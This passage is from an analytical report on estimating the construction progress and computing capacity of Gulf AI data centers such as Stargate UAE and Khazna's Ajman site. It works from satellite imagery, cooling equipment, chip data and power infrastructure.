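The last image, from November 13, 2025, was taken after the original opening date and shows considerable progress on the roof. In October 2024 Khazna had promised a data center "operational by Q3 2025" and complete within 15 months. Fifteen months from that announcement would end in January 2026, later than the promised opening. The two promises agree if Khazna started counting between April and June 2024, when the construction yards were already there. Khazna could also have planned to open part of the site before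 finishing the rest.

Either way, the schedule was ambitious. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. In April 2025 Khazna moved the date to December 2026, 26 months after the announcement and well within that range. The new date also covered less, only the "initial project phase".

An observer who ignored Khazna's first date and applied the usual range to October 2024 would have predicted an opening between April 2026 and April 2027. For a new project with few images, the usual range is probably the better starting point.

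### The record of Stargate UAE

Construction in Abu Dhabi went faster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the start of land clearing for the first two buildings to June 9, 2025, less than four weeks after the two presidents unveiled the campus. By November 16, both buildings were partly built, with no clear evidence of work on any others.

Official images cover part of the five months between. The Circuit's *UAE's Stargate AI project takes shape in partnership with U.S* describes a time-lapse video that G42 released in October, which shows at least seven cranes among large foundations. Developers choose what such videos show, but this one is fairly good evidence that the foundations existed. About 3,500 people were working on the project in October. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reports that by early December there were more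 than 5,000 workers and the steelwork weighed one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower.

In November 2025, Epoch AI judged the Abu Dhabi buildings to be three to six months behind the Ajman building. Ajman had gone from laying slabs to nearly finishing its steel between late May and late August, so this would put the Abu Dhabi buildings roughly between those two stages. Epoch AI thought they were being built faster than Ajman, and forecast that both would be operating by December 2026, with 200 MW of IT power. At Ajman's pace, they would finish between March and June 2027 if Ajman met its December 2026 date.

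The images support the judgment about speed. The Abu Dhabi buildings were partly up 160 days after clearing began. At Ajman, part of the foundation was still missing 171 days after the October 2024 image showed disturbed ground.

Epoch AI's forecast was close but early, though more accurate than the official schedule. Khazna announced on December 8 that the two buildings were finished and entering commissioning, so construction was about on time but the 200 MW was not yet running. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, had said in December 2025 that the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June 2026, the expected date was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*.

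This comparison depends on Khazna's own account of what happened in December. The company made the announcement at the GITEX Global trade fair, according to Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026), and it had launched the Ajman project at the same fair in 2024. The date of the fair is a poor guide to when the milestone was reached, because the buildings might have been finished weeks earlier or still have needed work.

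Epoch AI's public record is not enough to settle this. When the group updated its entry on November 23, 2026, the only high-resolution image in it was from November 16, 2025. The December 2026 figure was therefore a projection based on a year-old image, company statements, and estimates of chip supply. A current Sentinel-2 image could confirm that both buildings have roofs, but checking the cooling equipment and generators would require a sharper image.

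Epoch AI's forecast for the rest of Stargate UAE now looks too early. Its optimistic case assumed that eight more 100 MW buildings would all start in December 2025 and take 18 months each, like the first two, bringing the total to 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI then allowed for staggered starts and settled on January 2028. But in December 2026 crews were only mobilizing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper. If all eight buildings started that month and took 18 months, they would be ready in June 2028. A later date is more likely because Khazna is building in phases. Reuters' sources also expected most of the 5 GW project to move to other locations.

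### The Iranian video

On April 3, 2026, the Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened to destroy Stargate UAE if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. His video zoomed in from space on Google Maps to a patch of desert near the Abu Dhabi coast, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". It then cut to a "night vision" view of the same place that showed the campus, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens complete and utter annihilation of OpenAI's $30B Stargate*.

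Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. Reuters reported that this location "was not publicly known".

Much about the site was public before the video, though. The U.S. Department of Commerce had announced its emirate and approximate size in May 2025. G42 had released its time-lapse in October, and Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) included an official photograph of the construction. Officials had also published a second estimate of the size, 19.2 square kilometers instead of 26. These sources didn't pinpoint the site, but a patient observer could have looked for newly cleared desert near Abu Dhabi and compared it with the buildings in the video.

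Epoch AI had probably done something like this. Its entry includes a November 2025 satellite image and refers to December 2025 as in the future, so its researchers seem to have located the site months before the Iranian video. It is unclear when the entry became public. "Not publicly known" may therefore mean that no official or news organization had named the place, even though people outside the project could find it.

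It is also doubtful that Google had hidden anything. Tom's Hardware describes the Google view as apparently empty desert, whereas The Next Web (2026) calls it blurred. If it was empty, the simplest explanation is that the image was old, because the site was bare sand before June 2025. Blurring would be better evidence of concealment, but both descriptions can be right only if the image was merely of poor quality.

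Public directories now offer little help in finding the site. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* gives the location only as the vicinity of Abu Dhabi. Because of the geopolitical situation, Data Center Map has restricted addresses and coordinates in parts of the Middle East to paying subscribers. Baxtel, another directory, marks the location as withheld. Neither listing is dated, so we can't tell from them what the directories showed before April.

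The video shows that Iran knew the campus's location ten months after clearing began. It is weak evidence that such sites are easy to find, because Iran has its own satellites and possibly foreign help, may have had informants, and was looking for a project that two presidents had announced on television.

### How easy such sites are to find

Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that large data centers can be found because the massive chillers they need are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists has doubts about finding unknown sites because the buildings themselves can be too generic to stand out in an optical image.

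These positions are compatible, because chillers help an analyst recognize a data center once the analyst has chosen a plot to examine closely. Builders also install chillers late in construction. At Ajman, workers were still installing the roof 18 months after the earliest image of the construction yards, so a search for cooling equipment would probably have missed the site for at least that long.

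Epoch AI's successes mostly fit the doubtful view. It found the Mississippi site after reading about it, and the ones in New Albany because it was already examining the business park there because of Meta. In early December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The gap only partly reflects undetected sites, because Epoch concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. But Epoch acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

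Public permits also help identify American data centers, but Gulf sites may not have comparable records. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments put the documents online. These can give the site's address and owner, the number of generators and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI warns that such documents may not be available outside the US. It lists satellite imagery, company disclosures and chip availability, but not permits, as the basis for its Stargate UAE timeline.

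The lack of permit records matters most before construction starts, when satellite images can't show the planned buildings and an observer depends on what the developer chooses to announce. Tenders and the construction press provide some of the missing information, as they do at Al-Saad. But companies publish tenders to attract bidders, so a developer that approached a contractor privately would not need to publish one.

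Software might eventually find campuses by comparing free satellite images of a whole country month by month and flagging large new buildings for people to check. The Federation of American Scientists considers this mostly conceptual for now, because it would require a large set of example images and a model that could tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Training such a model for the Gulf would be hard because the region has few finished AI campuses to use as examples and its substations look like sheds.

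## Estimating computing capacity from cooling equipment

Once the chillers are installed, an observer can estimate how much heat a campus can remove, and from that how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI has published a method for estimating IT power from a count of cooling units, and the number of chips from IT power. The method is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 MW building from a 300 MW one. Converting power to chips requires information that no image shows, and a mistake in that step can cause a larger error than miscounting the chillers.

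### From fans to megawatts

The observer starts by identifying the type of cooling, because equipment that looks similar from above can differ greatly in capacity. Evaporating water in a cooling tower removes far more heat than blowing dry air over a coil. Epoch AI therefore uses separate models for cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. It built them from the specifications of hundreds of products, looking for visible features that correlate with capacity, such as a unit's footprint and the number and diameter of its fans.

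The next step is to count the fans. A sharp image of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, shows a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI's researchers recognized as air-cooled chillers. For chillers, the model uses the number of fans. For cooling towers, it also uses their diameter. A fan 5.5 m wide is about 18 pixels across at 30 cm resolution, so a one-pixel error in the diameter changes the calculated area by about 11%.

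Two formulas turn the count into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that chillers remove from power supplies and lights as well as from IT equipment. It must be between 1 and the peak PUE. According to a breakdown by SemiAnalysis, cooling systems typically use 60% to 80% of a data center's non-IT electricity, and electrical losses, lighting and offices account for the rest. At a peak PUE of 1.4, every 100 W of IT power comes with 40 W of overheads, of which 8 to 16 W would be losses, lighting and offices. If all of that heat ends up indoors, the cooling overhead is between 1.08 and 1.16. This range is approximate because the breakdown describes ordinary consumption, not peak capacity.

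Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at sites run by the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has evidence for another value. Khazna's sites would get 1.4.

Suppose an observer counts 110 chillers beside two halls, and the model gives 2 MW of cooling capacity for each, or 220 MW in total. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1 gives 200 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives 280 MW for the whole site. The formula has no separate term for spare chillers, which operators install so that a breakdown doesn't stop the servers. If 10 of the 110 were spares, the IT power would be about 182 MW.

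### The Omaha check

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each. Epoch AI's model uses these features to give a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. This can be compared with the towers' water flow capacity of 144,480 gallons per minute, listed in a permit document.

By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 W. At that rate, 144,480 gallons per minute correspond to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The model's estimate is within 1% of that.

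This is a good result, but it tests only one step of the method. The permit gives a flow of water, and the convention assumes that the towers cool this water by 10°F (5.6°C). If the actual drop is smaller, the same flow carries less heat. The check therefore confirms the model's estimate of the towers' size, but not how much power the servers can use.

Applying the formula mechanically to this building's 210.5 MW of cooling gives at least 175 MW of servers, since a peak PUE of 1.2 means the cooling overhead can't exceed 1.2. That is more than twice the 79 MW of IT power that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists for each building on the campus. The reason for the gap is unclear. A cooling tower ton includes an allowance of about a quarter for heat that a chiller's compressor adds, which might bring 210.5 MW down to 168 MW, and spare towers might account for some of the rest.

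### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the equipment around it:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maker's power rating for one AI chip. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14, based on expert advice and a reference design for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The two overheads multiply to 1.74 for that rack.

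Nvidia rates each of the rack's 72 chips at up to 1,200 W. Each chip accounts for 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 W of IT power, so the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 96,000 chips. Dividing the 2,088 W by the factor of 1.14 gives about 1,830 W per chip, or 132 kW for a full rack. Server makers quote about 120 to 132 kW for this rack, so the inputs are at least consistent with each other.

The observer converts a chip count to H100e by comparing peak speeds. Epoch AI uses operations on 8-bit numbers because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use them. An H100 can do 1.979 quadrillion of these a second. Nvidia's figure for each of the GB200's chips is 10 quadrillion with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and that most workloads can't use. Without it, the speed is 5 quadrillion, or 2.53 times that of an H100, so 96,000 of these chips come to about 242,000 H100e.

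Epoch AI's own figure for the first phase is 253,000 H100e. The difference of less than 5% is too small to matter, and a slightly different choice of chip or server would explain it. Both figures start from the same 200 MW and use much the same method, and neither is based on a count of chillers in Abu Dhabi, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

Product names can lead to chip counts that are wrong by a factor of two. A "GB200" is a module with two B200 chips, so the 72-chip rack holds 36 GB200s, and "50,000 GB200s" in a press release could mean 50,000 or 100,000 chips. In Epoch AI's experience, a phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 single B200s. Comparing one chip's speed with sparsity to another's without it would also make the answer wrong by a factor of two.

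The bigger problem is that the observer has to guess the chip generation when nobody has disclosed it. Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying and assumes they go into service one quarter after sale. For example, this method suggests the B200 for a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025. In Abu Dhabi even the owner is uncertain, though Epoch AI thinks it is probably G42, with OpenAI as the user.

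The table shows how changing one assumption affects the estimate for the first phase. The H100 and GB300 rows use Nvidia's power ratings of 700 W and 1,400 W and keep the overhead of 1.74, although older servers had somewhat different overheads.

| Assumption | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW of IT power, GB200-class chips | 96,000 | 242,000 |
| The same power, H100s | 164,000 | 164,000 |
| The same power, GB300-class chips (more power, same 8-bit speed) | 82,000 | 207,000 |
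| The same power, at the computing per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for the next 800 MW | Depends on the chip | 442,000 |
| 200 MW is total power at a peak PUE of 1.4, so IT power is 143 MW | 68,000 | 173,000 |

The fourth row comes from Epoch AI's forecast of 2.02 million H100e for the full gigawatt. Subtracting the first phase leaves 1.77 million for 800 MW, or 1.75 times as much computing per megawatt as in the first phase. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because Telecompaper describes the two buildings as delivering 200 MW "of computing capacity", which sounds like IT power. But the phrase comes from a trade-press summary of a company announcement, so the lower figure is still worth keeping in mind.

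The difference is even larger at Omaha, where Epoch AI estimates that the building that opened in April 2024 holds 40,000 H100e and the one that opened around June 2026 holds about 111,000. It expects a fifth building, in 2028, to hold about 401,000. All three have the same 79 MW of IT power and may look nearly identical from above, yet the newest would have ten times the computing capacity of the oldest. An operator can also replace the chips in an old hall without changing the roof, so an observer can infer from the opening date only which chips were probably installed first.

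Chip export limits provide another check on estimates for Gulf campuses, one that doesn't depend on images. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The 96,000 chips in the first phase would use nearly all of one year's allowance. Ajman, with 100 MW, would need another 48,000 if it got the same chips.

The limit also makes the forecast for the full gigawatt look doubtful. Filling the remaining 800 MW would take about 383,000 GB200-class chips, nearly four years' allowance. A single year's allowance of 100,000 chips would fill it only if each chip accounted for 8 kW of IT power, about four times as much as now. Epoch AI's date of January 2028 can still be right if the limit applies to each company separately, or if Washington has raised it or does so soon. Otherwise the campus could have finished halls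 without chips to fill them, and an observer counting chillers would greatly overestimate its computing capacity.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 200 MW, that range is 143 to 280 MW.

Where Epoch AI had a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the cooling model's output fell between 77% and 118% of it. That range is narrower than a factor of 1.4, but the largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Models usually do worse on new cases than on those they were tuned to fit, so the factor of 1.4 is the safer figure to use. Most of the sites in the database are also American, so the model may be less accurate in a desert.

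The estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity. Product specifications suggest that errors could be much larger, because a machine's capacity can range from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has to assume typical settings because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, an image can't show how fast the fans are turning.

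Abilene has the best evidence of any site discussed here. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building, from sources including direct reports, the cooling model, the chip model, and the substations and gas turbines on the site. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI chose 147 MW, and the highest estimate is 29% above that. Abilene is in a country with public permits, and its developer has published both the campus's power capacity and its number of chips. Observers of Gulf campuses will rarely have as many sources to compare.

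The estimates were much less precise for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and Epoch AI's calculations gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation calls this "in line" with the published capacity of 300 MW, which is true but generous, since the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom.

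A chip count narrows the estimate considerably. Colossus has about 200,000 chips. If all were H100-class chips rated at 700 W, the formula would give 244 MW of IT power, and the whole site would need 292 to 341 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. Epoch AI considers chip counts more trustworthy than cooling counts, but they are harder to get.

The worst error came from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW. The researchers caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which release heat into the air without evaporating water. An estimate of twice the true value might have looked plausible and gone into the database.

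### What desert heat changes

Nobody can apply the cooling model to Stargate UAE with confidence until the cooling type there is known. Air-cooled equipment is the best guess, and one Middle Eastern operator says in w.media's *Cooling without the cold* (2026) that it plans for high air temperatures while using as little water as possible. The capacity of air-cooled equipment depends heavily on the weather.

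An air-cooled chiller gets rid of heat by making its coils hotter than the air around them. As the air warms up, the compressor has to work harder and the machine moves less heat. ACHR News, a trade publication for the cooling industry, gives figures for one system. It produces 95 tons of cooling when the air is 85°F (29°C) and only 82 tons at 115°F (46°C), a loss of 14%. Over the same range its power draw rises by 31%, from 97 to 127 kW. (A ton of refrigeration is about 3.5 kW of heat.)

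Estimating capacity by counting machines requires knowing the temperature at which the manufacturer rated them. An industrial chiller manual, ManualsOnline's *Chiller Capacity and Derate Chart*, gives the standard rating at 35°C, with capacity falling above that. Linear interpolation between the two ACHR News figures gives about 91 tons at 35°C, so the system would lose roughly 10% of its standard capacity on a 46°C afternoon.

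For the 110 chillers in the earlier example, a 10% loss cuts the cooling from 220 to 199 MW and the IT power from 200 to 181 MW. An observer who used standard ratings in Abu Dhabi would overestimate the site's IT power by about a tenth. This error is worth correcting but small compared with a factor of 1.4.

Some manufacturers already include this correction in their listed capacities, so it is easy to apply twice by accident. Daikin's *EWAD-M-* chillers for the Middle East, for example, have listed capacities of 275 to 1,927 kW at 46°C, and taking another 10% off would be wrong. The heat is also unlikely to stop the chillers altogether. Daikin's can run in air of up to 55°C, as can Trane's *Ascend™ Air-Cooled Data Center Chiller* and data-center models from Johnson Controls.

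Cooling capacity is even harder to estimate for AI halls, because liquid-cooled chips can use fairly warm water, and a chiller delivers more cooling when it doesn't have to make the water so cold. Daikin's ratings are for water leaving the chiller at 6.7°C, while the Johnson Controls model is designed to supply water at 15 to 30°C. The industrial chiller in the ManualsOnline manual delivers 90% of its standard output with water at 7.2°C and 105% at 15.5°C.

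MSP Channel's *Johnson Controls releases second data centre reference* reports that a Johnson Controls reference design for very large AI sites needs 27% fewer chillers because it uses warmer water. If 73 chillers can do the work of 100, each does 37% more. This is a vendor's figure for its own design, but if it held in Abu Dhabi, it would outweigh the effect of the hot air, and the 110 chillers would support about 248 MW of IT power instead of 181 MW. This calculation combines figures from different machines, so it can't give a real estimate for any site. But it means that an observer who corrects for hot air and ignores warm water may end up further from the truth than one who corrects for neither. This could matter at Ajman, which uses liquid cooling, because satellite images can't show the water's temperature.

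Crowding is another source of error. Chillers packed closely together can draw in their neighbors' hot exhaust, so they perform as if the day were hotter. Peak+, a company that sells equipment to pre-cool the air entering chillers, describes a Californian data center with 22 chillers of 500 tons each, or about 39 MW of cooling in all. Computer modeling indicated that some would take in unacceptably hot air on the hottest days. Peak+ has a commercial interest in the problem, but Johnson Controls also claims that dealing with it saves 20 MW of peak power in its reference design. Air in the Gulf is hotter to begin with, so chillers there have less margin before they reach their temperature limits.

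Hot weather also raises a site's total power use. The system in ACHR News uses 0.44 W of electricity for every watt of heat it removes at 46°C, compared with 0.29 W at 29°C. Modern data-center chillers should be more efficient, but based on these figures, 1.4 seems a more sensible peak PUE for a Gulf campus than 1.2, and may be a little low. The choice of PUE affects estimates that work back from grid connection capacity to the servers, but not those that start from IT power.

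### When the type of cooling is uncertain

The mistake at Fairwater would be easy to repeat in Abu Dhabi. Besides air-cooled chillers, a desert campus might use dry coolers, large banks of fans and coils that cool water with outside air without evaporating any of it. Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design* uses them. According to Trane's *Water Conservation* (2026), they can replace an open cooling tower on the same water loop, with the chillers elsewhere in the system.

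From above, dry coolers look like rows of fans, and an observer could mistake them for chillers or cooling towers. Dry coolers can't cool water below the air temperature, so on a hot day the site also needs chillers, which may be indoors. The chillers in Trane's design handle up to 11 MW each, so a few dozen could serve a very large hall without being visible. The dry coolers would also release heat from the chillers' compressors, and an observer would have to subtract that heat to estimate the servers' share.

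If the equipment can't be identified, floor area gives a cruder estimate. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used machine learning to estimate missing power capacities for American sites from their floor area, climate and other features, after confirming that capacity and floor area are highly correlated. Free Sentinel-2 images are good enough to measure a large roof, so this method works even without sharper images. However, newer racks use more power in the same space, so a model trained on older buildings will tend to underestimate the capacity of new ones.

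Ajman could be a more useful reference for estimating the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus than any American site. Khazna has stated Ajman's IT capacity as 100 MW, and the same company is building the halls in Abu Dhabi, which has a similar climate. An observer with a sharp image of the finished Ajman data center could count its cooling units and divide 100 MW by that number. The resulting IT power per unit would already account for hot air, warm water and spare units. If the units in Abu Dhabi looked the same, the observer could multiply this figure by their number to estimate the IT power there without a general model. The method depends on Khazna's figure being true and on the two sites using the same equipment, but the observer could check the second condition from the images.

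### The objection of Pilz and Heim

These error figures help readers judge Heim and Pilz's objection that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists claims only that images allow broad estimates of capacity. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it went further and claimed to estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

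The objection holds up best on chip type, which Epoch AI gets from sales data and company statements and which its method cannot determine from images. The objection also applies to the number of chips, because that estimate depends on the type. On power, Heim and Pilz were probably too pessimistic. A factor of 1.4 is wide for an engineer but narrow enough for many policy questions about how much power a site could use, though not about how much it is using. Epoch AI's phrase about narrow margins also referred to satellite images combined with permits and hardware specifications, and permits may not be available in the Gulf.

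A hypothetical declaration shows how much the remaining uncertainty matters. If the UAE declared 240,000 H100e for the first phase in Abu Dhabi, and an observer's count of cooling equipment pointed to 200 MW, the true power could be anywhere from 143 to 280 MW, given the usual error. At the low end, with H100s, the site would have about 117,000 H100e. At the high end, with the computing per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for the next 800 MW, it would have about 619,000. The high figure is deliberately generous because it assumes chips that may not be on sale yet. Even so, the guess about chips contributes more to the spread than the error in power.

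Cooling equipment gives a more reliable upper limit on computing capacity than lower limit. Servers can't run for long without cooling, so a site that can remove at most 300 MW of heat isn't running a gigawatt of computers. The upper limit is less reliable for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard ones, which have no obvious fans outside. The lower limit is much weaker because chillers may stand next to an empty hall. For an agreement that capped computing capacity, the upper limit is the useful one because it could rule out a violation at a small site. At a site as large as Stargate UAE, however, it would often be well above the declared figure, and inspectors would still need to find out which chips were inside.

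## Reading power plants and substations

A campus can't use more electricity than its grid connection and its own generators can deliver, so power equipment gives a second upper limit on computing capacity that doesn't depend on identifying the cooling correctly. The hard part is deciding which equipment serves the campus. Gas turbines inside the fence almost certainly do, but much of the electricity for the Abu Dhabi campus will probably come from distant plants that also supply homes and factories.

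### What a gigawatt looks like from above

High-voltage lines are easy to follow because their towers cast long shadows and run for miles. Leaving aside a small correction, a standard three-phase circuit carries:

Power = √3 × voltage × current

A 400 kV circuit carrying 2,000 amperes delivers about 1.4 GW, and a 132 kV circuit carrying 1,000 amperes delivers about 230 MW. Taller towers suggest a higher voltage, but no image shows the current.

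Transformers are more informative, because all the grid power that a campus uses has to pass through them. The Federation of American Scientists looks for them at open American substations as large boxes among steel frames and metal conducting bars. Suppose a campus has four transformers, each rated at 150 megavolt-amperes, or about 142 MW of usable power. Together they could deliver up to 570 MW, which would support 407 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. If the operator keeps one as a spare, the campus can count on only about 430 MW, but the upper limit stays the same.

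Gas turbines range from a few megawatts to more than 500 MW, so an observer has to measure them as well as count their stacks. In an open-cycle plant, the exhaust goes straight up the stack. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another turbine, so it also has large boilers and equipment to cool the steam.

Solar fields are the easiest to overestimate. TAQA, an Abu Dhabi utility group, is a partner in a project that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. Mistaking the panels' rating for the actual supply would overestimate it about fivefold. Supplying 1 GW for a day takes 24 GWh, which the panels can produce in the equivalent of 4.6 hours of full sun. Full batteries could then deliver 1 GW for 19 hours. At about 10 square kilometers per gigawatt, typical of desert solar plants, the panels would cover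 about 50 square kilometers, twice the area of the AI campus.

| Equipment | Does it give an upper limit on the campus's power? |
|---|---|
| Transformers at the campus's own substations | Yes, for grid power, if the observer finds all of them |
| Gas turbines on the site | Only together with the grid connection, unless there isn't one |
| High-voltage lines | Loosely, because they may also serve other customers |
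| Backup generators | No. Epoch AI finds that they often match the site's peak power but can fall far short of it, increasingly so at the largest AI sites |
| Solar fields, batteries and power plants elsewhere on the grid | No |

### Three substations and 35 turbines in Memphis

xAI's Colossus is a useful test case because the local utility published figures for its substations. In July 2024, Memphis Light, Gas and Water marked two of them on a Google Earth image, an existing one of 8 MW to the northeast and a future one of 150 MW to the northwest. A satellite image from October 2025 shows a third to the southeast, about the same size as the northwestern one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from the likeness that it could also supply about 150 MW.

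The utility's statement supports this. In May 2025 it reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and a substation to supply it was under construction.

The estimate was good, but it wasn't a blind prediction, which made the test easier. The utility's statement was five months older than the satellite image. The method also relied on the known capacity of a neighboring substation, a figure that also came from the utility. The numbers may not measure the same thing. Since 8 and 142 add up to exactly 150, they may describe what the utility had agreed to supply, and the new substation might be able to deliver more.

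xAI had also brought in gas turbines, so the whole site could use more than the 300 MW supplied by the grid. According to the Federation, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. The October satellite image shows 12 turbines.

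The Federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation. The photographs show how many there were, but not which of them legally needed a permit. A limit on something countable is still about the easiest kind of rule to check from above, but in Abu Dhabi an observer might have no published limit to compare the count with. The photographs were also taken from an airplane, on a flight commissioned for the purpose. An observer is unlikely to get permission for such a flight beside an air base, and would have to rely on a sharp satellite image instead.

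### How Abu Dhabi plans to power its campus

The U.S. Department of Commerce named nuclear, solar and gas as the campus's power sources but did not give each one's share. Utility documents provide some of the missing detail.

The gas-fired power is to come at least partly from the 1 GW Al Dhafra plant, which TAQA is building for about 3.6 billion dirhams ($980 million) to "provide power to data centre projects". TAQA has a 24-year agreement to sell the electricity to Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the emirate's sole buyer and supplier of electricity, rather than directly to the campus. TAQA's transmission company will extend the grid to new customers.

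The plant's name is a poor clue to its location, because Al Dhafra is the name of both a region covering most of the emirate's west and the air base near the campus.

The National (2025) places the main solar project, which has 5.2 GW of panels, at Al Wathba and gives 2027 as its opening date. Its developers completed the financing in June 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). Because the solar project is not due to open until 2027, the first 200 MW of the AI campus will have to start on electricity from other plants.

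MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) cites an industry source who said the gas plant's purpose was to back up the solar plant. If so, the two plants together guarantee about 1 GW, not their combined capacity of 2 GW. TAQA also calls the gas plant "flexible baseload", which suggests that it may run more often than a pure backup would. Stargate UAE alone would need 1.4 GW at a peak PUE of 1.4, so it would probably still draw on the rest of the grid.

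The country's only nuclear plant, Barakah, is on the coast far to the west and has a capacity of about 5.6 GW. Its reactors were running before work on the campus began. If the campus takes some of their output, other customers will need replacement electricity, probably from gas. The campus's nuclear share is therefore mostly a matter of accounting, and no satellite image could confirm it.

The campus could also generate its own power. Abu Dhabi offers a "self-supply" license for this, according to Chambers' legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). On-site turbines would be much easier to attribute to the campus, but the guide predicts that EWEC and similar state-backed buyers will remain central to most large power projects in the region.

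In 2025, DataVolt and NEOM, the state-backed developer of the area, presented the Oxagon campus in Saudi Arabia as a net-zero project. But NEOM's largest solar and wind farms, about 4 GW in all, are for a hydrogen plant at Oxagon, so an observer can't assume they supply the data center. The campus could also meet a net-zero target by using gas power at night and making up for it with solar power by day. A power-purchase contract or a substation on the campus would be better evidence of how it will get its electricity.

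### Contracts and tenders in place of permits

Power plants need lenders and contractors, and the records these leave can partly replace the public permits that Gulf sites may lack.

TAQA's financing announcement for Al Dhafra gives the plant's cost, capacity and contract length, states that debt covers about 85% of the cost, and names 14 banks, including HSBC and Agricultural Bank of China. Lenders to such projects normally hire engineers to check the plans, and they pay out the money as construction advances. The announcement is therefore stronger evidence of a real plant than a groundbreaking ceremony, although the engineers' reports stay private.

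Cost gives a rough check on capacity. Al Dhafra costs 3.6 billion dirhams per gigawatt. According to Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026), the 2.6 GW Taweelah C gas plant will cost 7.76 billion dirhams, which is about 3 billion per gigawatt. Al Dhafra's higher figure is odd because open-cycle plants like it are usually cheaper. Haste might explain the difference, since TAQA describes the pace of construction as "unprecedented". Still, the two figures are close enough that neither capacity looks badly wrong.

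Tenders can be more useful for finding equipment. In July 2026, the utility that serves Ajman sought contractors for three substations that would step power down from 132 kV to 11 kV. MEED's *EtihadWE tenders $150m Ajman substation project* (2026) names the districts as Bahya, Rumaila and Liwara. An observer could look for new construction in each district to learn what a local 132 kV substation looks like, which is the kind of reference the Memphis estimate relied on. The tender's summary doesn't link any of the three substations to the data center.

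Bonds are less specific, because money for a whole grid can't be traced to one campus's substation. TAQA sold $1.75 billion of them in October 2026, for listing in London, according to MEED's *Taqa issues bonds to finance grid expansion* (2026). It can spend $1.1 billion of this on renewable power and grid projects, and the rest on general corporate purposes. A prospectus for such a sale normally describes the company's main assets, contracts and risks. It is more trustworthy than a press release because misleading investors can have legal consequences.

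### Whose electricity is it?

A power plant's stated purpose can change before it is built. In 2024, Abu Dhabi planned about 5 GW of gas plants mainly to support its AI strategy, according to MEED's *Taqa to award Dhafra open-cycle gas power plant contract* (2024). EWEC lists a similar amount of capacity, 2.6 GW by 2027 and 2.5 GW by 2028, to help meet peak demand.

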